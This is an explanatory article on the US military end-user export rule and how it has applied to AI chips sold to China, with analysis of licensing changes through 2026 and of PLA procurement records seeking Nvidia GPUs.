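# The US military end-user rule and its role in AI chip export controls

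## What the rule forbids and how it grew

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exporting civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. Dual-use items have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the regulations. Most goods can be exported without a license, but some require one from BIS.

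Section 744.21 of the EAR, the military end-user rule, requires a license to send certain goods to military users, or for military uses, in China and six other countries. It is a buyer-based control, which means it depends on who will use the product or what they will do with it. Such controls can stop goods that would otherwise ship freely to the same country. Item-based controls depend on the product and its destination, whoever the customer is. BIS gives sensitive products a classification number on its Commerce Control List, and exporters use that number and the destination country to determine whether they need a license.

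### From end uses to end users

The rule began as a narrower control on China alone. BIS's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) required exporters to get a license for certain goods that had previously gone to China without one, if they knew the goods were destined for a military end use there. The July 2006 draft had drawn 57 public comments totaling more than 1,000 pages, and BIS responded by cutting the item list from 47 classification entries to 31. The remaining entries covered about 20 product areas, such as aircraft engines, lasers, inertial navigation systems and depleted uranium. BIS expected the new license requirement to affect only about $5 million of goods a year, and it promised to review applications case by case.

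BIS rejected two other requests from exporters. They asked to be held responsible only for what they actually knew, but BIS kept the EAR's usual test, which includes what they had reason to know. They also asked for a published list of military buyers in China, which BIS refused because the control depended on how an item would be used, "not necessarily by whom".

In 2014 BIS extended the military end-user rule to Russia and Venezuela, where it covered military end users as well as military end uses. For China it still covered only end uses, so it didn't apply when a PLA office bought a listed item for a non-military purpose. BIS (2020) added Chinese military end users in an amendment published on April 28, 2020 and effective on June 29, citing China's "widespread civil-military integration". The amendment also widened the definition of military end use, added 17 classification numbers to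 the item list, many of them for electronics and telecommunications, and replaced case-by-case review with a presumption of denial.

Before the change, BIS had received two or three applications a year under the section, which it attributed to exporters expecting a refusal. By late December 2020 it had received several hundred, along with more than 80 requests for guidance, some of which concerned 34 named organizations. BIS then named 102 military end users, 57 of them Chinese and 45 Russian, in *Addition of 'Military End User' (MEU) List to the Export Administration Regulations* (2020). It had declined to publish such a list in 2007. (The often-repeated figure of 103, with 58 Chinese companies, comes from BIS's press release *Commerce Department Will Publish the First Military End User List* (2020), issued two days earlier.) A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy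 and sometimes the Treasury adds names to the list by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote.

The country coverage kept growing. Burma and Cambodia were in by the end of 2021, Belarus came later, and in March 2024 BIS (2024) added Nicaragua, pointing to the government's human rights abuses and its military cooperation with Russia. In the December 2024 version of the section, BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, the seven countries fall into two groups:

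| Countries | Items that need a license | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Those on a set list, Supplement No. 2 to Part 744 | Presumption of denial |
| Belarus, Russia | Everything subject to the EAR | Policy of denial, with case-by-case review for basic food and medicine |

BIS's introduction to Part 744 makes the same division. For China, then, the rule applies only if the buyer is military and the product is on the item list. Whether an AI chip is on the list depends on how the chip is classified.

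### The two definitions

The core prohibition covers exporting a listed item, reexporting it from one foreign country to another, or transferring it within a country. Anyone doing so needs a license if they have knowledge at the time that the item is intended "entirely or in part" for a military end use in China or for a Chinese military end user. A sale to a military end user needs a license even when the item will serve a civilian purpose, as BIS confirmed in its FAQs on the rule, *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use*, last updated in December 2021.

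Under paragraph (f), an item has a military end use if it becomes part of a military item. Military items here are those on the US Munitions List, which covers weapons and other defense articles, and those in the Commerce Control List's "600 series" or its entries with numbers ending in "A018". The definition also covers anything that "supports or contributes to" developing, making, installing, operating, servicing, repairing or refitting a military item. Since 2020, any one of those activities has been enough by itself.

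BIS has read the broad phrase "supports or contributes to" fairly narrowly. The FAQs define it as "direct facilitation" and give installation, inspection and test equipment as examples. Every part of the definition also requires a connection to a military item on one of the lists. The definition therefore clearly covers a computer that helps to design a missile, but probably not one that runs an army's payroll. The rule would still apply to the sale of the payroll computer, because the army is itself a military end user.

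That status comes from paragraph (g), which defines military end user in two parts. The first covers the national armed services, the national guard and national police, and government intelligence or reconnaissance organizations (apart from military-intelligence bodies, which have their own rule). The second covers people and organizations whose "actions or functions are intended to support" a military end use. In its FAQs, BIS described these as organizations that develop, produce, maintain or use military items, including state-owned enterprises.

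BIS has said that no specific volume of military work is needed for a company's activities to make it a military end user. A firm engaged exclusively in civilian work is outside the definition, but a firm that makes parts for both airliners and fighters is inside it, even for a shipment meant for the airliner line. The definition does not settle whether the intention that counts is the organization's own or that of the state directing it. The answer could determine whether the rule covers a company whose products have many uses.

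### Knowledge, notices and the list

An exporter violates the core prohibition only if it has "knowledge", which the EAR define broadly. The term covers both positive knowledge of a fact and awareness of a high probability that the fact exists or will occur. BIS can infer such awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts. The regulations don't quantify "high probability". In practice, the exporter has to investigate the customer and judge whether the findings amount to knowledge. The law firm WilmerHale highlighted this burden in the title of its client alert on the FAQs, *New Commerce Department FAQs Require Due Diligence by Exporters* (2020).

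BIS can also make this judgment for the exporter. Under paragraph (b), it may inform a company, by letter or public notice, that a particular export needs a license because of an "unacceptable risk" of military use or diversion. This power covers "any item", including products that are not on the item list. BIS may give notice orally, but must follow with a letter within two working days. Goods already in transit may go no further until the exporter has a license. Because the letters are confidential, one supplier may know that BIS regards a customer as military without a competitor knowing. BIS gave this as one of its reasons for publishing names in 2020.

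The Military End-User List is a public form of the same notice. If a listed organization is a party to the transaction, the exporter needs a license for anything on the item list and doesn't have to work through the definitions. An unlisted organization may still be covered, because the core prohibition applies to everyone who meets the definition. BIS explained when it created the list that it could not name every military end user. In March 2024, for example, BIS (2024) told exporters that they needed a license to sell the relevant items to Nicaragua's armed forces, even though the list named no one in Nicaragua.

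The August 2026 version of BIS's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 744* is a short list of only Chinese entities, none added after January 2021. Most are aircraft, engine and aerospace firms. The others include a shipbuilder, a satellite weather bureau, an oceanography institute and Hong Kong's Government Flying Service. The list does not include the PLA itself, any university or any of China's well-known AI developers. An exporter who screened customers only against this list would clear nearly every buyer that matters for AI.

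Outside China, an exporter may treat the list as complete, because the section covers a Chinese military end user located in another country only if the list names it. In August 2026 every address on the list was in mainland China or Hong Kong. An unlisted overseas subsidiary of a Chinese arms maker is therefore not a military end user under this section, whatever it does. Selling to it can still require a license if the exporter knows that the goods will go on to a military user in China.

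BIS reviews license applications under the rule with a presumption of denial, and the only exception to the license requirement is for certain US government shipments. BIS has said that an applicant can overcome the presumption by showing an exclusively civil end use consistent with US national security, for instance by documenting what goes to a Chinese supplier and what comes back. The presumption also applies to goods that need a license for some other reason if they are going to a military end use or end user, so it can affect products that are not on the section's own item list.

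### The Entity List and the military-intelligence rule

People often confuse the Military End-User List with the Entity List, which is older and much broader. BIS puts foreign parties on the Entity List for activities, military or not, that are contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. Each entry specifies which items need a license and how BIS will review applications. The Military End-User List applies the same terms to everyone on it and covers only the items listed for section 744.21, so for many organizations an Entity List entry is the heavier restriction. An organization can fall under both regimes, and the exporter must then satisfy both. A further rule would extend such restrictions to subsidiaries owned 50 percent or more, but BIS has suspended it until January 10, 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Section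 744.21 also has an open-ended definition of a military end user, which can cover organizations that no official has named and has no equivalent in the Entity List.

BIS created section 744.22, the military-intelligence rule, in January 2021 with *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021). It covers the intelligence and reconnaissance organizations of the armed services and the national guard. The February 2025 text, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, gives the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department as the example for China. The rule has no item list, so an exporter with knowledge of such a customer needs a license for anything subject to the EAR, and BIS again presumes denial. Civilian intelligence agencies remain under section 744.21. In 2024, BIS's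 *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* proposed reworking both sections and adding a category of "military-support" end users.

### Four buyers

Suppose an exporter has a computer that is on the item list, and four different customers in China want it.

A PLA unit is the easiest customer to classify. It is a military end user because it belongs to the "national armed services", whether it wants the machine for targeting or for payroll. Only organizations at the edges of the military raise doubt. For a military hospital, BIS told exporters to consider its actual relation to the armed services and the patients it treats. A finance or personnel office under the defense ministry counts if it is part of the armed services or itself develops, produces, maintains or uses military items. If the unit does intelligence work, section 744.22 applies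 instead and the item list no longer matters.

A university with defense contracts is much harder to classify. Suppose its materials department tests alloys for fighter engines and its linguistics department wants the computer. The rule covers entities whose "actions or functions are intended to support" military end uses, and the materials department meets that test. But BIS applies the test to the "specific end user", and the section does not make clear whether that means the department or the whole university. One weapons contract could be enough to make the whole university a military end user, since there is no minimum volume, but the linguistics department may fall outside the rule if it is assessed separately. BIS was asked almost exactly this question and answered that it depends on all the facts, including the university's military work and the department's own research, so two careful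 exporters could reach opposite conclusions. The nature of the contracts also matters, because army research unconnected to a listed military item does not obviously support a military end use. If the army owns the university, the exporter must also consider whether the university is part of the armed services.

The third customer is a reseller bidding for a PLA tender. According to BIS's FAQs, the end user is whoever finally uses the item abroad, so a reseller that only passes the computer on is not a military end user. The license requirement therefore depends on the words "knowledge" and "intended". If the exporter has seen the tender, or the reseller has named its customer, the exporter knows that the machine is bound for the PLA and needs a license. Whether it needs one is less clear when it knows only that the reseller has some military customers. BIS's answers about distributors and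 systems integrators suggest that this general awareness is not enough to require a license for mass-market goods. Those answers mention only resale for a military end *use*, but the regulation also covers resale to a military end *user*, so an exporter who relied on the FAQs alone could overlook the license requirement for ordinary office machines bound for an army headquarters.

Timing creates another gap, because the rule tests what the exporter knows "at the time of the export". A reseller may buy stock in March and bid for the tender in June, in which case the original exporter had no knowledge to act on. The reseller's delivery to the PLA is still a transfer within China that needs a license, but the duty to apply falls on the reseller, a Chinese trading company that wants the sale to go through.

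The last customer is a private AI company that publishes a model for anyone to use, which the PLA later adopts. On an ordinary reading, releasing a general-purpose model is not an action "intended" to support the operation or development of weapons, and it is the PLA, not the company, that chooses to download it. BIS reasoned similarly that a systems integrator using mass-market items in products for the general market is not a military end user merely because some of its customers are. The computer itself also stays in the company's data center and the PLA receives only the model, which makes "direct facilitation" of a military item difficult to argue.

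But if the company adapts the model for a weapons system, or signs a contract to keep it running inside one, it is helping to develop or operate a military item. Every later shipment to it then needs a license, including hardware for its consumer products. The section offers little help with the many plausible cases in between, such as answering a military user's support requests or accepting a research grant from a defense institute. Adoption by the PLA does not affect shipments already made, but the exporter cannot safely ignore a press report of it when making the next one. The exporter must either find out what the company's relationship with the PLA is or ask BIS for an advisory opinion. BIS could remove the doubt for all exporters by putting the company on the Military End-User List.

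## When the rule covers an AI chip

Under the core prohibition of section 744.21, a seller who knows that a Chinese buyer is military needs a license only if the chip meets two conditions. The chip must be subject to the EAR, meaning that it falls under US jurisdiction, and it must be on the section's item list, Supplement No. 2 to Part 744. Until October 2022, it was unclear whether graphics processing units (GPUs), which do much of the computing for AI, met either condition.

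### The item list

Three entries matter most for AI hardware. In the March 2024 text, BIS's *Control Policy* (2024), they are as follows:

| Entry | Description in Supplement No. 2 | AI hardware it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| 3A991 | "Electronic devices, and 'components' not controlled by 3A001" | Individual chips |
| 4A994 | "computers not controlled by 4A001 or 4A003" with an Adjusted Peak Performance above 0.5 weighted teraflops | Servers |
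| 5A992 | "Equipment not controlled by 5A002" | Chips and servers with encryption functions |

BIS added 3A991 and 5A992 to the rule's list in April 2020, when 4A994 was already on it. These entries cover products that fall below the stricter entries and that a civilian customer in China could ordinarily buy without a license.

It was unclear whether 3A991 included GPUs. Its heading seems broad enough for any chip, but the most relevant paragraph at the time, paragraph a, concerned microprocessors. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concluded that the expanded military rule covered central processors and custom AI chips "but probably not GPUs". Khan thought the plain language of 3A991 arguably did cover GPUs, and elsewhere in the paper he cited paragraph a for them. But AMD, a US chip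 designer that competes with Nvidia, classified its GPUs as EAR99, the label for goods that no entry on the Commerce Control List describes. EAR99 goods are not in Supplement No. 2, so the core prohibition did not stop anyone from selling them to the PLA.

Exporters usually classify their own products, though they can ask BIS for a ruling. Nvidia, the largest designer of GPUs, publishes its classifications in *Export Regulations* for information only and without warranty. In October 2022, BIS added a paragraph on fast chips to entry 3A991, which suggests that many GPUs had been outside it. The paragraph would have been largely unnecessary if the entry had already covered those chips.

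From 2020 to 2022, the list therefore appears to have covered a GPU if it was properly classified under 3A991 or 5A992, but not if it was properly EAR99. A complete server could be on the list even if its GPUs were not, because 4A994 depends on the performance of the whole computer.

In 2022 a CSET team led by Ryan Fedasiuk studied PLA purchase records and wrote that most of the chips were GPUs, "which are not a controlled commodity". It was true that no export-control entry for GPUs required a license for every customer in China. The statement was also right about the military end-user rule if the GPUs were EAR99, as AMD maintained. But it was too broad, because a GPU classified under 3A991 did need a license if the exporter knew it was going to the PLA. The team's wider conclusion, that probably none of the sales had required a license, also had a basis that didn't depend on classification,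 since the chips had been made in Taiwan and South Korea.

### Chips made abroad

A chip designed by a US company is not automatically subject to the EAR. The EAR covers goods exported from the US, wherever they were made, but a chip shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to China never enters the US. In 2020, the US had two main ways to bring such a chip under its jurisdiction, and Khan explained why neither worked well for GPUs.

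One was the de minimis rule, which covers a foreign-made product if enough of its value comes from controlled US content. For chips that were not themselves controlled, the threshold for China was 25 percent. But US intellectual property does not count toward the percentage once it is part of a physical product. Khan gave the example of AMD sending a processor design to Taiwan for manufacture. The design added nothing to the total, however much of the finished chip's value came from it.

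The other was the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. The general version in force in 2020 applied only when the US technology and the resulting product were both sensitive enough, and the regulations did not define "direct product", so it was hard to tell whether the rule covered a particular chip. That year BIS had written a much broader version for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, covering chips from any factory that used US chipmaking equipment, but it had not written one for the PLA.

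The same GPU could therefore need a license if shipped from California but not from Taipei, even if the seller knew that the PLA was the customer. According to CSET, no other country specifically regulated chip exports to China, except for some field-programmable gate arrays (chips that a customer can reconfigure after purchase) covered by multilateral agreements.

### From military buyers to advanced chips

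BIS first restricted Nvidia's best GPUs by using the military rule. In August 2022 it told the company that it needed a license to send its A100 and forthcoming H100 to China, including Hong Kong, or Russia. The requirement also covered systems containing those chips and any future Nvidia chip with roughly the A100's performance. According to the company's filing, reproduced by Shacknews in *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*, the reason was the risk of use by, or diversion to, a military end use or end user. AMD received a similar notice.

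The law firm Lowenstein Sandler traced Nvidia's letter to section 744.21 and noted that BIS rarely sends such letters (*Global Trade & National Security's Trade Matters Newsletter*, 2022). Since the notice power in paragraph (b) covers any item, BIS did not have to decide whether a GPU belonged in 3A991. It also did not have to show that a particular customer was military, and an exporter could not avoid the requirement by showing that its customer was civilian. Although the legal basis was still a control on buyers, the letter in practice restricted the chips themselves. Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales (McGregor, *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*, 2022).

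In October 2022, BIS turned this approach into a general rule with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule created entry 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers containing them, and required a license to export either to China, whoever the buyer was. Its purpose was still partly military. BIS said it wanted to restrict exports that would advance China's "military modernization and surveillance efforts".

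The rule also applied to chips made abroad. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), described new and expanded foreign direct product rules for advanced computing items. An advanced GPU made in Taiwan with US technology now needed a US license to go to China even if it never passed through the US.

BIS added paragraph p to 3A991 to cover weaker chips. According to *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*, a summary from Berkeley Lab's export control office, the paragraph covers chips that can either perform at least 8 trillion operations a second or transfer data to other chips at 150 gigabytes a second or more. Even ordinary gaming GPUs meet the first threshold. Supplement No. 2 includes all of 3A991, so the new paragraph also widened the military end-user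 rule and removed most of the earlier doubt about GPUs.

BIS added computers containing these chips to 4A994, but Supplement No. 2 includes only 4A994 computers that exceed 0.5 weighted teraflops. That measure is based on 64-bit arithmetic, which AI chips often do more slowly than the lower-precision arithmetic used for AI. On a literal reading, the supplement could therefore cover a chip sold separately but not a server containing it.

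The first version of 3A090 also did not cover chips designed to stay just below its limits, such as Nvidia's H800. The Washington think tank CSIS (2025) pointed out that the H800 was not restricted before October 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s. BIS rewrote the entry in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), replacing the original tests with two simpler paragraphs and adjusting 3A991.p to match. After this change, the H800 needed a license for any customer in China.

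These changes left the military end-user rule with two uses. For weaker chips, it can still be the only reason a sale needs a license. An exporter can ordinarily sell a 3A991 GPU to a Chinese games company without a license, but not to a buyer it knows is a PLA unit. However, the new direct product rule for advanced computing was written for chips at the 3A090 level, so a weaker GPU made in Taiwan and shipped directly from there may be outside US jurisdiction unless another rule covers it.

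For advanced chips, the military test mainly affects whether BIS grants the license. Paragraph (e)(3) extends the section's presumption of denial to these chips when the buyer or use is military. This made little difference at first, because BIS also presumed denial for most advanced chips going to civilian customers in China. It mattered much more once BIS relaxed the policy for civilian customers.

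BIS can also control weaker chips without the military rule. Section 744.23 requires a license for 3A991 chips, among other items, if the exporter knows they are for a supercomputer in China. BIS gave a military rationale in the 2022 letter, but when it restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, it instead cited the risk that the chip would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025).

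### The January 2026 rule

BIS relaxed its policy for some advanced chips on January 15, 2026, with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still need a license to send Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X or similar chips to China, but BIS now reviews applications case by case if they meet certain conditions. The policy covers chips with a total processing performance (a measure of computing speed) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It limits the computing power of a product's exports to China and Macau to 50 percent of the computing power shipped to US customers.

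It applies only to exports from the US to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for the same chips if they are shipped to China from a third country or to a Chinese company's data center elsewhere. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to pass through the US to qualify. An independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves, and the applicant must show that the exports will not delay orders from US customers or divert manufacturing capacity from them.

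In the certification, the applicant must confirm that the chips are not for a military end use or military end user as defined in section 744.21, the military end-user rule, or for a military-intelligence end use or end user as defined in section 744.22. It must also confirm that no such user will get remote access to the chips, meaning use over a network without possessing them. The certification also excludes weapons programs and parties on the Entity List.

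The certification requires more of a seller than the core prohibition, which depends on what the seller knows. An H200 applicant has to certify that there is no military buyer or use, with no express exception for facts the applicant doesn't know. The same uncertain definitions apply, so a university with a few weapons contracts is as hard to classify as it is under the original rule, but the applicant now has to commit to an answer.

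Much of the supporting information comes from the customer. The applicant must describe to BIS the customer's physical security and its "Know Your Customer" procedures, the checks meant to keep prohibited users from renting the chips. It must also list the intended remote users of any rented computing service if they are located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or have a parent company there. BIS has said it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certification by whatever methods it considers appropriate. If the applicant doesn't provide the certification or commit to providing it before export, BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial.

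Companies that rent out computing power face two further restrictions, which also apply to their customers. They may not give a military user direct or indirect access to an algorithm trained on the chips. They also need BIS authorization to transfer a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) to anyone not disclosed on the license, if the model was trained on the chips. Read literally, the second restriction would prevent a Chinese cloud company from publishing the weights of a model it trained on licensed H200s. Section 744.21 contains no such restriction.

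### Licenses and shipments

BIS approved far more chips in the first half of 2026 than China received. It approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in November and reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the think tank IAPS, estimated that the 50 percent cap would allow a similar number, 890,000 GPUs. However, the records start before the January rule and may not cover exactly the same chips.

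On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing had been blocking imports, so a US license alone did not ensure delivery. ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, received their first H200s in August, after Beijing loosened its restrictions. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), US licensing allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

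BIS's checks also appear to have been weaker than the certification suggests. Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The New York Times found that the Commerce Department had cleared a Beijing firm called New Matrix to assemble H200 servers, even though the firm had empty offices and ties to a blacklisted company, Wise Road. That account comes from a summary, Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), and does not establish that any chips went to the military. Ties to a blacklisted company would not necessarily disqualify a buyer, because the certification excludes parties that are themselves on the Entity List, and the rule for their subsidiaries remains suspended.

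### One order on three dates

Suppose a Chinese reseller orders 16 data-center GPUs for a PLA laboratory. The laboratory is a military end user because it is part of the armed services. Neither the laboratory nor the reseller is on the Entity List, and the laboratory does no intelligence work.

In mid-2021 the order is for A100s, and section 744.21 is likely the only rule that matters. The seller needs a license if it ships from the US, the chips are classified under 3A991 or 5A992, and it has knowledge that they are going to the laboratory. BIS would almost certainly refuse the license. If the reseller conceals its customer and nothing else reveals the laboratory, the seller can ship without a license. If the chips are properly classified as EAR99, or a supplier sends them directly from Taiwan, the seller probably needs no US license even if the order names the laboratory.

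In 2023 a seller of A100s would need a license because of the chip and its destination, whether or not it knew about the laboratory. Shipping from Taiwan would no longer avoid the requirement. BIS would presume denial even for a civilian buyer, so the order would very probably fail whether or not the reseller told the truth. An order for H800s could still succeed early in the year, because those chips needed a license only if the seller knew of the military buyer or some other restriction applied. A direct shipment from Taiwan might have avoided even that requirement. Once the October 2023 rule took effect, the H800 order would be treated like the A100 order.

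By February 2026 the reseller can order H200s, but the seller still needs a license. If the seller knows about the laboratory, it cannot truthfully make the certification. BIS would apply a presumption of denial under both the chip policy and paragraph (e)(3), and would almost certainly refuse the license.

But if the reseller hides the laboratory, the application could succeed, which was very unlikely in 2023. The reseller would have to present a plausible civilian customer with a secure facility, screening procedures and a list of any remote users who must be disclosed. BIS and the other reviewing agencies would then decide based on that information and whatever else they found. The decision would depend largely on whether anyone discovered the real customer.

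## What Chinese military purchasing records show

Chinese military units post many of their requests for goods online, and some of these notices specify the exact chip. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 CSET analysis by McFaul and Bresnick, reports that a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s in May 2025, the same number as in the order imagined above. Such notices are good evidence that the PLA wants US-designed chips, but much weaker evidence of how many it gets.

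### How researchers read the notices

A PLA purchase can produce several public documents. A unit may announce that it intends to buy something, publish a tender or request for quotations describing what it wants, and later post a notice naming the winning bidder. Neither a tender nor an award notice proves that the goods arrived, although press accounts often describe both as purchases.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, almost all from before the award stage. The CSET team used keywords and a language model to find them in a larger set of procurement documents. The model also translated the requests into English and extracted the main details. The researchers checked some translations by hand and consulted the Chinese originals when analyzing individual requests.

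The collection is not a representative sample of PLA purchasing, because it leaves out classified purchases and the PLA posts these requests partly to attract companies it has not worked with before. Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests prototypes and experiments, and none was for a major weapons system. The findings are also hard for outsiders to check. The notices are no longer online, and CSET considers them too sensitive to cite individually, though it invites readers with questions to get in touch.

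### The 2020 baseline

*Silicon Twist*, a 2022 CSET study by Ryan Fedasiuk's team, shows what the PLA was buying before the US restricted advanced chips for every customer in China. The team searched 66,000 purchase records that military units and state-owned defense companies published in 2020. It found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, including GPUs, field-programmable gate arrays and custom AI chips. Four US companies, Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi, designed nearly all of them. The team found no orders for high-end AI chips designed by Chinese companies such as Hygon or Huawei's HiSilicon.

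These awarded contracts are stronger evidence than tenders, but they covered few chips. Even if all 97 had been GPUs, they would have filled only about twelve eight-GPU servers. The true number was probably higher, since the team could count only chips identifiable in public records.

The PLA bought through seven intermediaries, none of which was on the Entity List or the Military End-User List. CSET noted that the US designers may not have known who the final customer was. Since CSET concluded that probably none of the 97 chips had needed a license, the contracts are not evidence of smuggling. The PLA could apparently get these chips through ordinary trade in 2020.

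### Requests after the chip controls

WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses and their owners, has done a newer and larger study. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarizes an analysis of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a specific model of accelerator, a chip for AI or other heavy computing. WireScreen has a commercial interest in showing that Chinese buyers are hard to trace, but that is not a reason to doubt its counts.

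| Nvidia chip | Records naming it | When every buyer in China came to need a US license |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | October 2023 |

These are counts of records, not chips. A single record can cover one card or a whole cluster, and can list more than one model. Not every record indicates a violation, because the study period began three years before the chip controls.

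The A800 figure is the most relevant to the military end-user rule. Nvidia designed the chip to stay within the 2022 limits, and WireScreen attributes the 70 records to the roughly twelve months when it was legal to sell in China. During that time, the buyer-based rules were the main US barrier to the PLA buying an A800, but PLA units still requested the chip in public notices.

The buyers included the Rocket Force, the Air Force and the Cyberspace Force. In January 2024 a Cyberspace Force unit wanted servers with A100-class GPUs that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Other units worked on war games and simulations of nuclear explosions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. The largest contract in the study, worth 396 million yuan (about $55 million), was for a 474-node computing cluster at the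 National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2015. WireScreen's announcement does not name the chips in that cluster, so the contract can't be assumed to belong in the Nvidia total.

WireScreen examined twenty procurements in detail and mapped a network of 374 firms, ranging from large listed companies to businesses with one employee. Some buyers and suppliers disguised what they were trading or who was behind the sale. The count of 374 is not directly comparable with the seven vendors of 2020, because it covers a wider commercial network and more years. But CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2025 study of AI-related award notices, also found a broad supplier base. Close to three-quarters of its 338 suppliers reported no state ownership ties, so a screening list of state-owned arms companies would miss most of the suppliers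 in the study. The suppliers reporting no such ties won 764 contracts.

The procurement records alone do not support the claim in WireScreen's title that the PLA "has been acquiring" the chips. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* points out that the records do not show whether restricted items reached the military. WireScreen also found failed tenders and shortages among suppliers, so some requests went unmet. Its claim that the controls made chips harder and more expensive for the PLA to obtain is better supported than any estimate of how many chips reached the military.

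CSET's more recent work describes what the chips were for. The laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s wanted to use language models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics. In July 2025, three months after BIS restricted the H20, another request was for a server containing H20s to run simulations. McFaul and Bresnick thought the system could be useful for modeling weapons, among many other tasks. They counted hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, some of which were for controlled chips.

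PLA units have also tried to rent computing power. A July 2024 request for supercomputer time required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 GPUs. The Joint Logistics Support Force awarded a 20-million-yuan contract for GPU time to a commercial computing company, according to WireScreen. When the military rents chips inside China, they can stay in a civilian data center while it uses them over a network, so US officials have no new shipment to stop.

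CSET has promised a fuller study of the PLA's requests for computing hardware but does not appear to have published one by the end of November 2026. The April analysis gives examples and an approximate number of requests, but no total for the chips involved.

### Military systems built on civilian models

The PLA can also benefit from US chips that it never possesses or rents. McFaul and Bresnick reviewed requests for systems using models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other Chinese developers, many of which had trained their models on US-designed chips. In August 2025, a PLA unit requested a DeepSeek-based system for translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison. Other requests were for systems to control groups of unmanned vehicles, produce propaganda and run a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions.

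In October 2025, Reuters reported seeing a dozen PLA tenders from that year indicating the use of DeepSeek models, and only one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. If that is true, DeepSeek might be a military end user, though the tenders alone are not enough to establish that it is one.

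McFaul and Bresnick argue that limiting Chinese companies' access to computing power would also slow the PLA, since those companies make China's best models. This seems plausible if the PLA needs models close to the frontier, but it is less clear for translation or document writing, which an older model may do well enough. The procurement requests do not show how well the systems worked or how much their usefulness depended on US chips. Some of the Chinese developers had also reportedly trained their models on the outputs of US models, so chips were only one source of American help.

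### Universities and Nvidia's partners

In June 2026, Bloomberg reported in *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs* that at least seven Chinese universities with military ties were seeking access to Nvidia's H200 chips. Two of them, Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University, belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities closely tied to China's defense industry. Bloomberg could not tell whether any of the seven had succeeded, and it found no evidence of export violations.

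An October notice on Northwestern Polytechnical University's website recorded the purchase of two Nvidia H200 chips from a Chinese supplier for 874,700 yuan ($123,000), according to *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026). The university does research related to military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the US Entity List since 2001.

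The chips were for the university's management school, so the purchase is a real example of a problem with applying section 744.21 to universities, which is whether to assess the school or the whole university. The exporter would not have to decide here, because the Entity List names the university.

The university had also signed five contracts that year to rent computing power. Two, awarded in January, each gave its cybersecurity school seven months' access to a server with eight H200s for about 441,000 yuan. That is roughly what the management school paid for each H200 it bought, so renting could be much cheaper than buying for a short project. Baptista found little in the records about where the chips came from or where the rented servers were.

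Beihang also bought four A800s in April, and Shenzhen University bought three H100s in September. According to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026), CNN reported on November 19 that at least six blacklisted universities had disclosed purchases of restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, two of them in the previous few months.

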